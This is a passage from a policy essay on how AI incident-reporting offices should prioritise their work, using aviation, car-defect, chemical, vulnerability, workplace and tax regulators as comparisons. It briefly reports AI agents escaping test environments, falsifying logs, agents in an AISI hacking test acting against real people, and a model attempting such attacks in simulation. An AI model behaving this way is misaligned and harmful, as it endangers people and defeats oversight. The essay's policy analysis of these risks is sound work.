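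Few reports go much further than a first reading. In an older account, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20 per cent. NASA does fully process every report on topics the FAA wants to watch, such as hazardous materials and drones. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports.

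One alert began with a pilot's report that an aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence after the owner fitted small upturned tips called winglets. The FAA looked for similar cases, found about forty, and began a formal safety review. Nobody was hurt, so a ranking based on damage would probably have put the original report near the bottom, but an experienced reader could see that it was strange.

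NASA acknowledges that no one knows how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become safer for many reasons, and there is no comparable country without such a system to serve as a control. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, so counting them is a poor way to measure how often a problem occurs. Charles Billings, who helped design the system, thought its value came from studying the narratives carefully rather than counting them.

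### Why copying the aviation system failed in rail

People usually attribute much of the Aviation Safety Reporting System's success to its independence from the regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer what they know. Aviation uses separate systems for the two purposes.

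The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design and also hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. In a September 2025 filing, NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year, compared with 126,000 from aviation. Processing costs about $3 million a year for each system, or roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per rail report. Most of the aviation reports, about 107,000, come automatically from airlines that already collect them from their staff, but the rail system has no such feed.

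The failure in rail suggests that AI companies might not use even a trusted, confidential channel if a government opened one. Voluntary reports are still worth pursuing, because most warnings come from events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that the comparison cites, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm.

Mandatory reporting can help even if analysts read few of the reports. The same comparison cites research on American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because companies took more care when they expected to have to report a breach. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Where states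 closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

### The ignition switch

A regulator can miss a problem even after its specialists have read the decisive evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, missed a fault in General Motors cars this way. A light knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

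The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes how NHTSA sorted complaints. The agency received nearly 78,000 in 2014, about 330 per working day, and one employee read them all. That employee spent half of each day on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint. Roughly a tenth of the complaints went on to eight specialist screeners. The employee estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of complaints named the wrong part of the car and that a quarter lacked the detail needed to tell whether there was a safety problem.

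Manufacturers had to send NHTSA reports sorted into 24 categories, though an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. GM filed descriptions of the same ignition fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling", "Electrical" and "Steering". NHTSA's own contractors filed a driver's 2003 complaint about it under headlights. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" by writing "strange odor". NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and its director of defect investigations said the office relied on the "honor system".

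Even so, NHTSA received the correct explanation in 2007, in a Wisconsin state trooper's findings on a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash. The trooper had searched NHTSA's own website for similar complaints and concluded that the ignition switch had probably turned and prevented the air bags from inflating. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file but did not record the connection. NHTSA had also commissioned a special investigation of the crash, which suggested the same cause, but the defects office did not review the report.

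That September a screener proposed an investigation into the air bags, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel believed the air bags were not meant to inflate in those crashes, because the cars had left the road and the drivers were not wearing seat belts. An air bag specialist had also found that these cars drew complaints at roughly the same rate as similar models.

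The specialist's comparison was reasonable evidence, but it could not show whether the cars had a different fault from their rivals. The office focused on the complaint rate, which the trooper's explanation did not affect because it was a single document about a cause. Officials did too little when they refused the proposal, given what they could have known at the time. The explanation was already in the office's files, and reading it properly would have taken only hours. A senior official had written that the proposal looked like "one we want to jump on".

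The panel asked for the issue to be monitored. The screener assigned to it left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener considered reviving the proposal but dropped it because the complaint rate had fallen. From 2012 GM sent most of its documents in a newer file format that NHTSA's software could not read, and staff noticed only after the recall. They had reviewed one of 13 relevant reports from that period. Between early 2013 and the recall, the initial screener passed on for further review only 3 per cent of complaints about the cars affected by the deadly fault, compared with the usual 10 per cent.

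The office's habits made it hard to correct an early mistake. Screeners told the auditors that they needed more and more incidents to reopen a rejected proposal, a rising threshold that lets neglected signals pile up. They also learned to propose what managers would accept, and one described using a "gut feeling" for the office's "appetite". Managers preferred investigations likely to end in a recall. About 70 per cent of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did, but nobody could tell from that rate which proposals the office had wrongly rejected.

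GM shares the blame. The audit did not examine whether the company had told NHTSA everything, but in September 2015 GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect and agreed to pay $900 million. More honest reporting might have led to a recall years earlier, but NHTSA's air bag screeners would still have had no training in air bags.

### More staff, the same number of investigations

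NHTSA began reorganising its defects office in 2016. Staff who had specialised in parts of the car now covered particular manufacturers, which should have made it easier to connect a fault in one part, such as a switch, with a failure in another, such as an air bag. The office also introduced a risk score (red, yellow or green) based on severity and frequency, and a priority score to rank each new issue against the others.

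The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that staff in the relevant divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But NHTSA opened an average of 21 defect investigations of the two main kinds a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 23 a year from 2015 to 2017.

The number of investigations understates what the office achieved, because manufacturers often recall a car after an informal discussion. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed further review, opened 88 investigations of all kinds and oversaw 966 recalls. Some of the extra staff time presumably went into reviewing more complaints, since the share that received a closer look rose from 10 to 43 per cent, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

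The new scores had much less effect than intended because investigators often did not assign them. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors picked the two highest-scoring issues from each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of those ten, including three rated red. The average age of the issues was 771 days. A red score did not oblige anyone to open an investigation, and an issue could reach the weekly meeting on "hot issues" because of media attention.

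Investigations also took far longer than planned. The first formal stage had a target of 120 days but averaged 617 in a sample from 2018 and 2019. A sample from 2021 averaged 296 days, but half of those investigations were still open and had been running for less time, so the lower average may not show progress. Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers and the time managers needed to word refusals tactfully.

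Poor records wasted some of the effort. NHTSA decided not to investigate one possible defect because it thought the manufacturer had agreed to act. Four months later the manufacturer could not recall discussing it and had done nothing. An AI office that settles matters by telephone with a few large developers could easily have the same problem.

Recent figures also show a loose connection between staffing and investigations. NHTSA as a whole grew from 675 employees in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024 (Fortune, 2025), then began losing more than a quarter of its workforce (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees*, 2025). Yet it opened 28 defect investigations from mid-March to November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024, according to *Open for Business*, a review by the law firm Sidley. This suggests that managers' willingness to open cases matters as well as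 headcount. It does not show that the agency manages as well with fewer people, because opening an investigation is much easier than finishing one.

### Small caseloads and open refusals

The US Chemical Safety Board has a few dozen staff and investigates only a handful of accidents at a time. It chooses them by weighing deaths, injuries, damage and effects on the surrounding community against what the industry could learn. It explains what happened and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. Since 2020, companies have had eight hours to report to the board any chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage, so it learns of many more accidents than it can investigate.

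The board built up a backlog even though it selected few cases, because each investigation takes so long. Its report on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, for example, took two years. A body that opens six investigations a year and finishes four will have ten more unfinished after five years. By 2022 the board had well over a dozen overdue investigations, which it cleared by the end of 2023. It has since begun publishing short accounts of serious accidents that it did not investigate in full. An AI office could do the same for cases that deserve more than a line in a database but less than ten analyst-days.

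NIST, the parent of the American AI centre, fell behind after promising to analyse every entry in the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalogue of software flaws. Its analysts add a severity score, a list of affected products and the type of weakness to each entry, and companies use these details to decide what to repair first. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work, and thousands of entries were soon waiting for analysis. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by that September, but submissions rose by about a third in 2024 and the backlog kept growing.

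NIST then committed to analysing fewer flaws. In 2025 it set aside most unanalysed entries from before 2018. Since April 2026 it has given priority to flaws attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. It still lists the others but does not schedule them for analysis.

Staff can apply these rules quickly because the facts they depend on are quick to check. Ranking flaws by known attacks also makes more sense than ranking AI incidents by past harm, because an attacker who has used a flaw once will probably use it on the next unpatched computer. However, NIST may reach a dangerous flaw only after someone has exploited it. Users can at least see which entries nobody has analysed and look elsewhere for help, whereas nobody outside NHTSA could tell that the agency had stopped monitoring the Cobalt in 2008.

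The cost of handling reports depends largely on what a government commits to doing with them. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed rules that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. It expected about 210,000 reports over roughly a decade, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the government. The government's share is about $5,700 per report, more than 200 times what NASA pays to process an aviation report. The comparison is rough, because CISA's estimate includes setting up and enforcing the scheme, while the NASA figure covers only a processing contract. But if a legislature funds an AI office on the aviation model and expects it to respond like a cybersecurity agency, the office will be badly short of staff.

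### What better targeting is worth

Audits can show that an agency chose badly in particular cases, but not how much better it could have done overall. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2023) estimates this for workplace inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates and, because it could not inspect them all, chose some at random. Random selection matters because workplaces that inspectors pick themselves may differ from the rest in ways that also affect later injuries.

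On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. If OSHA had inspected those workplaces, it could have prevented more than twice as many injuries. Simply inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The researchers valued either change at over $1 billion across the decade they studied.

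The gain comes partly from the difference between injury rates and injury totals. Suppose one workplace has 50 employees and 10 injuries, and another has 1,000 employees and 80 injuries. The smaller one has the higher rate, 20 per cent against 8. But if an inspection cuts injuries by 9 per cent at either, it prevents 0.9 injuries at the small workplace and 7.2 at the large one. Larger sites take longer to inspect, so the gap per inspector-day is narrower. The doubling is an estimate of what would have happened under rules that OSHA never tried, and employers might have behaved differently if they had known about them.

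A simple forecast of total harm captured most of the benefit, which is encouraging for an AI office. The office could start by asking companies how many people use the faulty system, which most can answer in a day, and later try to model what each investigation would achieve.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants to audit the tax returns most likely to contain large errors, but it also needs to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. Peter Henderson and colleagues designed a single weighted lottery that serves both aims in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2023), a study with the IRS. The lottery sorts returns by predicted error and draws more heavily from those with larger predicted errors, but gives every return some chance of an audit.

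For instance, a tax agency might have 1,000 returns and time for 100 audits. A hundred returns look suspicious and contain average errors of $5,000, while the other 900 average $300. Auditing all the suspicious returns would find $500,000 in errors but provide no information about the rest. Auditing 90 suspicious returns and 10 ordinary ones, chosen at random within each group, would find about $453,000. The agency could then estimate the total by counting each suspicious result about 1.1 times and each ordinary one 90 times. On average, this gives the correct total of $770,000, but with only ten ordinary audits, any single year's estimate could be far off.

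The researchers tested their method on past results from the agency's random audit programme, so they knew the errors even in returns that a targeted programme would have skipped. The method found about as much unpaid tax as methods designed only to maximise revenue, while keeping the national estimate unbiased. This supports giving low-ranked AI reports some chance of examination, at least where predictions are imperfect enough that the top-ranked reports are not much more useful to examine than the next group down. However, the test was a simulation on historical audits, and taxpayers who learn the selection rule may change how they cheat.

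### Where the comparison with AI fails

Each of these agencies has more sources of reports than an AI office does, or more stable ones. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name, airline and date from a report, because thousands of other pilots might have written it. If a report describes hundreds of agents escaping from a frontier developer's test environment, removing the company's name still leaves perhaps five or six candidates, and people in the field will quickly guess the right one. An AI version of ASRS could protect individual employees better than it could protect their employers.

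*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, harms from general-purpose models cross many industries, and the field has almost no labour unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. A close working relationship with a few companies could also lead the regulator to adopt their point of view. Having few developers helps with some of NHTSA's problems, though, because an office can compare every company's filings line by line and notice when one uses unusual wording.

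Cars also stay the same long enough for slow methods to work. A 2005 Cobalt was still the same car in 2014, and by then NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models. AI developers replace or update their models within months. An investigation that took 617 days would usually end after the model had left the market, although its conclusions might still apply to successors with similar training. One version may draw too few reports to show a pattern, and combining reports across versions risks mixing different faults. An AI office therefore needs preliminary findings within weeks, even if more of them turn out to be wrong.

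There is no settled list of causes for AI incidents. Even an agreed list doesn't ensure consistent filing. In the ignition-switch case, GM and NHTSA's contractors filed the same fault under several of 24 agreed categories. But once the engineers looked, they could agree that a switch had turned. Investigators of an AI agent may have its complete log and still disagree about whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a bad one or pursued something its training had rewarded. An oversight office also can't hire report readers with ten years' experience of AI agents, because such agents have not existed for that long. For now, keeping the original narrative of every report would be safer than relying on codes that analysts may have to redo.

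The lack of outcome data matters most. The workplace study could count injuries for five years after each inspection, and the result of a tax audit is a sum of money. An AI office that investigates a false statement or an escaped agent has no agreed measure of what would have happened otherwise. Without one, it can copy these targeting methods but cannot tell whether it is choosing the right cases.

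It could start to collect such data by selecting cases at random, as OSHA has done. Suppose an office has 40 similar reports, none of them urgent, and time to investigate 20. It could pick the 20 at random, then compare how often the faults in the two groups had recurred a year later. Even if investigation cut recurrence from 50 to 25 per cent, a single round would probably be too small to establish the difference. California, New York and Illinois could pool their results, since their laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

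## Risks that have produced few or no incidents

A random trial of investigations works only for faults that recur often enough to count. It can't help with an event that has never happened. No office has a file on an epidemic that AI helped to start, or on a model that escaped its developer permanently, so neither danger appears in a queue of cases, however carefully analysts sort it. This suggests an argument against letting incidents decide what an oversight body works on:

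1. Most of the expected harm from AI may lie in rare, extreme events.
2. Such events may give few recorded warnings.
3. Oversight bodies direct their attention to recorded incidents.
4. So extreme risks get too little attention.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that more attention would reduce the extreme risks. Critics can dispute any of these points.

### Harm concentrated in rare events

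In some fields, a few events cause most of the harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, more than all other terrorist attacks in the United States over the past half-century combined. An analyst who had estimated the danger from the average death toll in the twenty years before 2001 would have badly underestimated it.

AI may not resemble terrorism, and the claim that a catastrophe would dominate total losses is suspiciously easy to make, because anyone can imagine one with a large enough loss. Records of past incidents can't show whether the claim is true because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, incident counts alone don't measure risk.

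Harm from AI may be concentrated in a few extreme events because thousands of businesses could be running copies of the same model. One car crash rarely causes another across the country, so the yearly total stays fairly steady. But a flaw in a widely used model, or a thief who copies it, could do damage in many places in the same week. Extreme events could therefore plausibly account for much of the expected harm, though nobody knows whether their share is 20 per cent or 95 per cent.

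### Whether small accidents warn of large ones

If many small accidents precede each large one, an office that studies ordinary incidents is also working on catastrophic risks. The classic version of this idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

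Critics, notably the safety engineer Fred Manuele, object that Heinrich's original records don't survive, so nobody can check the ratio. Later counts also gave different figures. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, counted ten minor injuries for each serious one. The more important objection is that managers applied the ratio to every accident on a site, although Heinrich was describing groups of similar accidents.

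Suppose a chemical plant records 300 minor injuries a year, of which 290 are slips and cuts and 10 come from gas leaks. New floors and better gloves prevent 200 of the slips and cuts. The injury rate falls by two-thirds, but the chance of an explosion stays the same.

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* calls it the worst American industrial accident since 1990. At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine all five of its US refineries.

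BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) separates personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can lead to fires and explosions. BP had improved its personal injury rates considerably and "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A Department of Energy (2007) safety advisory repeated this finding and put the resulting fines at more than $21 million.

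The panel did not show that the misreading caused the explosion, because its terms of reference excluded investigating the causes of that accident or assigning blame. But it found the same weaknesses at all five refineries, including slow investigation of near misses, and warned that time without a process accident can lead to complacency.

Texas City only partly supports the claim that extreme events give few recorded warnings. The refinery had two other fatal accidents in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board also found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the same vent system that released the vapour in 2005. In most of them flammable vapour escaped but happened not to ignite, so the injury rate was a poor way to detect these warnings.

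An AI office can infer very little from a fall in chatbot complaints about the chance that an agent will escape its developer's control. Escapes from test environments and falsified logs are more useful warning signs, as gas leaks are at a refinery, which is a good reason to make companies report near misses of those kinds. Even a perfect record of them could miss some dangers. A spy service that steals a model's weights may leave no trace, and the first model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen might do so without any earlier model having come close. Refinery engineers also had decades of explosions to teach them which warning signs to count, and AI offices have no comparable history.

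### What the British institute works on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a counterexample to the claim that attention follows incidents. Its May 2025 research agenda covers what it calls "the most serious emerging risks from AI". The areas include cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people's opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The agenda also gives more weight to technical remedies, such as better safeguards and methods for keeping AI systems under control.

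The institute's published work fits the agenda. AISI put 97 posts on its blog between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Their titles and summaries allow a rough sorting:

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Tests of models and safeguards, and methods or tools for testing | About 50 |
| Trends and forecasts | About 8 |
| Incidents | 3 |
| Partnerships, grants, other research and news | About 36 |

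Some posts could go in more than one row, since a series of tests is also evidence of a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on evaluations since November 2023. The forecasting posts cover questions such as whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and what crimes AI will make possible.

All three incident posts are about the institute's own accident in July 2026, when agents in a hacking test acted against real people. They are among the nine posts starting with its August incident report, and none of the 88 earlier posts was mainly about an incident. Another of the nine describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same kind of attack in a simulation, which it did more often than earlier OpenAI models. Checking whether a dangerous behaviour is spreading is sensible, and nine posts are too few to establish a habit, but the change is in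 the direction the argument implies.

Blog posts are a poor measure of analytical attention. The three incident posts followed about two months of disrupted work for several teams. The institute also says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. This may explain why only two of its 41 posts from January through October 2026 were about biology, while nine were mainly about hacking or computer crime, not counting those about the accident.

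The institute has this freedom partly because no law requires it to review incident reports. Cal OES must review what developers send it, so its analysts have to spend time on incidents but not on forecasts. Attention is therefore more likely to follow incidents at offices that receive reports than at institutes that run tests.

### Certain harms and unreliable forecasts

Some people agree that extreme risks get little attention and think they should. Current harms have victims, who have a claim on a public institution, and an office can find out within months whether its work helped them. Analysts who spend a year on a distant danger may pick the wrong one and have nothing to check their conclusions against.

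The record of AI forecasts offers some support for this view. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

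In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original prediction, which had looked wrong in March, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

Unreliable forecasts can err in either direction, and some dangers may arrive early, so unreliability doesn't justify treating a danger as zero. It does make it risky for an office to devote its spare time to one detailed scenario. It is safer to spend much of that time on measures that would help with many dangers, such as securing access to companies' logs and staff who can interpret them. These measures would also help the victims of present harms.

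### What expected value leaves open

Calculating the expected harm looks like a neutral way to divide an office's time, but it often leaves the answer open. Suppose one problem causes a steady 100 units of harm a month. Another causes nothing in most months, but each month there is a small chance that it will cause a loss of 1,000,000 units. Experts put that chance somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. The expected harm is then

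0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units a month at the lowest estimate, and

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units a month at the highest.

The expected harm from the rare event is therefore anywhere from a tenth of the steady harm to ten times as much. Taking a middle figure doesn't settle the comparison, because there are several to choose from. The average of the two ends of the range is 0.0505 per cent, which gives 505 units. The midpoint on a scale of tenfold steps is 0.01 per cent, which gives 100 units, the same as the steady harm.

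Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. The chance that ten years will pass without the event is 89 per cent at the highest estimate and 99.9 per cent at the lowest, so the office would learn little about which estimate was right if the event didn't happen in that time. Over the same ten years, the steady problem would have done 12,000 units of harm.

The division of staff should depend on how much harm their work would avert, as in the ranking of cases by value per analyst-day. Suppose an office has 100 analyst-days a month. The first 20 days it spends on either problem remove 10 per cent of that problem's expected harm, and the next 80 days remove another 10 per cent. The table shows the units of harm averted each month.

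| Days on the steady harm / the rare event | If the chance is 0.001% | If it is 0.01% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 / 20 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 117.5 |
| 20 / 80 | 11.8 | 27.5 | 185 |
| 0 / 100 | 2 | 20 | 200 |

Moving 20 days to the rare event gives up 2.5 units of progress on the steady harm and averts between 1 and 100 units, so it is worthwhile across most of the range. Going further, to 80 days, is harder to justify or reject. Two offices could accept every number in the table and still choose differently. One that wants to lose little if the danger turns out to be remote would stop at 20 days, and one that most fears missing a large danger would go on to 80.

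Assigning analysts to the rare risk is worthwhile only if they can reduce it enough. If 20 days of work removed only 0.1 per cent of it, they would avert at most 1 unit of harm, and the office would do better to spend those days on the steady harm. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because for some extreme risks nobody has shown what an extra analyst would accomplish.

Expected value also counts a single loss of 1,000,000 units the same as a loss of 100 units a month for 10,000 months. An office can learn from a steady harm and correct its mistakes the next month, but a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody able to correct anything, which is a reason to give it extra weight. However, identifiable people suffer the steady harm now, and many citizens would think it unfair to leave them without help in order to guard against a catastrophe that might never happen. An office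 cannot choose between these values by calculating expected harm.

### Protecting time for long-horizon risks

The simplest remedy is to reserve a share of staff time for long-horizon risks. In the example above, that would be 20 of the 100 analyst-days, which managers could move to incidents only with a written decision. The office should count days worked rather than positions on an organisation chart, since FEMA lost much of its capacity for disasters while its formal structure survived. The drawback is that in a crisis, such as an uncontrolled AI agent in someone's network, some qualified people would keep forecasting instead of helping with the response. In an office of five, the reserved share would be one person, and the programme would end if that person resigned.

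A reserved share also protects only against a shortage of people. More testers would not have made it safe to run the hacking tests that AISI paused after its July accident, because the test environment needed tighter controls.

A separate horizon unit gives the work a manager who will defend it, and its members can develop skills that incident work doesn't teach. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a reposted advertisement, describes a job at AISI that calls for experience in forecasting, quantitative modelling and national security indicators. But such a unit may write papers that nobody else in the organisation uses. Another advertisement suggests a way to avoid this. AISI wants researchers to model particular ways of losing control of AI, such as deception by an AI system that a company uses internally, and to turn the models into specifications for testing teams.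 Incident analysts can then use the test results. The advertisement describes AISI's intentions and isn't evidence of how well the approach works.

An office can also agree in advance what will trigger more work on a danger. For example, it could decide that when a public model reaches a time horizon of 80 hours, two analysts will spend the next month on automated hacking. Agreeing early is easier because no company yet has a product at stake and nobody has to admit a mistake. It also removes much of what would otherwise delay a response once the trigger is met.

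Triggers for long-horizon risks can't depend on incident counts, which may stay at zero until a catastrophe happens. Test results and measures of capability are better, but they are uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If an office had set a trigger at 24 hours, the upper end of that range would have crossed it, but the central estimate would have been only halfway there. The rule has to specify which figure counts, or officials will argue about it when they should be acting.

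Triggers can also lead staff to fixate on the chosen indicators. For example, staff who track only the length of tasks an AI system can complete may miss a danger that doesn't require long tasks, such as a short answer to a question about nerve agents. A yearly review of the triggers by people who did not choose them would help.

### Reports that don't wait for an incident

California already requires one kind of regular report on long-horizon risk. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, and these should arrive even if nothing has gone wrong.

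Reading the summaries need not take much time. If five developers each sent four a year and an analyst spent two days on each summary, the total would be 40 analyst-days a year. Most of the benefit would come from comparing the summaries. An analyst who saw that a company had dropped a risk from its list, or had started to let its models approve their own code, could ask why.

The weakness of the summaries is that developers write them. The duty covers the company's own assessments, so its value depends on how thorough those are, and a summary can omit evidence that would let a reader disagree. Outside assessors face a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR had unusual access and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of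 the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen everything were unsure what it meant.

Anthropic's reason may well be good for a public document. It is much weaker for a confidential report to a government office, which could ask to see the evidence behind a summary when something looks odd. However, Cal OES may not have anyone who could interpret that evidence.

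OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more demanding document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI wrote in September that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Such documents would arrive before a decision, whereas a quarterly summary may arrive after it. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and its guidelines don't give anyone outside the company the final decision.

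An office that adopted every remedy at once could overload its staff. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that head office had done this to the refineries by sending them too many well-meant initiatives, which may have made the plants less safe. A body with forty specialists could reasonably start with the quarterly summaries and two or three clear triggers, and reserve a share of staff time to deal with any problems these reveal.

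### The evidence dilemma

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early, on poor evidence, and acting too late. They list fully automated AI research among the problems that SB 53 leaves for later, and it could make AI advance much faster than legislators can gather evidence about it.

Waiting is riskier when the technology changes quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the length of tasks that models could complete also doubled every few months, and the pace was increasing.

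In November 2026, an office might postpone work on a danger because that danger requires an AI agent capable of a month's skilled work, or about 160 hours. The best public models can do up to 27 hours' worth. If the trend continues, they will pass 160 hours in a little over nine months, so a review scheduled for two years later would come more than a year too late. One group of American car-defect investigations took 617 days on average. In that time, on the same trend, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow about fiftyfold.

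The date is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the nine months to about five or about thirteen and a half. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

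A time horizon does not measure danger directly. An agent that completes half of a set of well-defined software tasks may fail at a month-long attack on a defended network, where mistakes alert the victim. But an attacker can run many agents and needs only one to succeed, so an attack could also succeed before the average agent can carry one out.

The dilemma is much milder for an office deciding what to study than for a legislature deciding what to forbid. A bad law may take years to repeal, and companies will have built their products around it. If two analysts spend three months on a danger that turns out to be remote, the office loses about 120 analyst-days and can then move the analysts to other work. Early study can also be wasted because tests designed for this year's models may be useless for next year's. An office can limit this waste by reviewing postponed dangers every quarter.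 On the present trend, models' time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reviews, compared with about 10 over a year.

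## What the theory predicts for AI oversight, and the record from 2023 to 2026

AI oversight bodies are too new for the statistical tests used on budgets, but the theory behind those tests also makes predictions about single episodes, and anyone can check those predictions against dates and documents.

| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy barely changes for a long time, then changes a great deal at once | Friction holds back the response to weak signals | Moderate steps that keep pace with the evidence |
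| One vivid indicator drives the burst | People under pressure let one indicator stand for the whole problem | Officials cite several kinds of evidence and act on each |
| More friction means a later and larger response | Unanswered signals accumulate | Slow institutions act as early as fast ones, or act late and do little |
| The burst displaces other work | Staff time is fixed in the short run | Other work continues at the same rate |
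| New rules fit the last incident | Officials look for solutions while the event is still in view | Rules cover dangers that have not yet occurred |
| New bodies outlive the attention that created them | Their staff and clients keep working on the problem | Governments close or hollow out the bodies when interest fades |

The six predictions were chosen in late 2026, when much of the record was already known. A match between the predictions and the record is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a successful forecast would have been.

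### Britain's turn to extreme risk

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By early November, Britain had held an international AI safety summit and founded its AI Safety Institute. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change to a perceived crisis and to arguments that presented AI as a threat to humanity.

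The change took about seven months, and no accident preceded it. The vivid indicator was a forecast, so Britain in 2023 looked more like an office locked on predictions than on reported harm. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee complained that this narrow focus on safety could leave the country behind on AI. According to Tech Monitor, the complaint surprised people in the industry, who saw the government as hands-off. Both views were understandable, since ministers talked a lot about extreme risk but imposed no new duties on developers.

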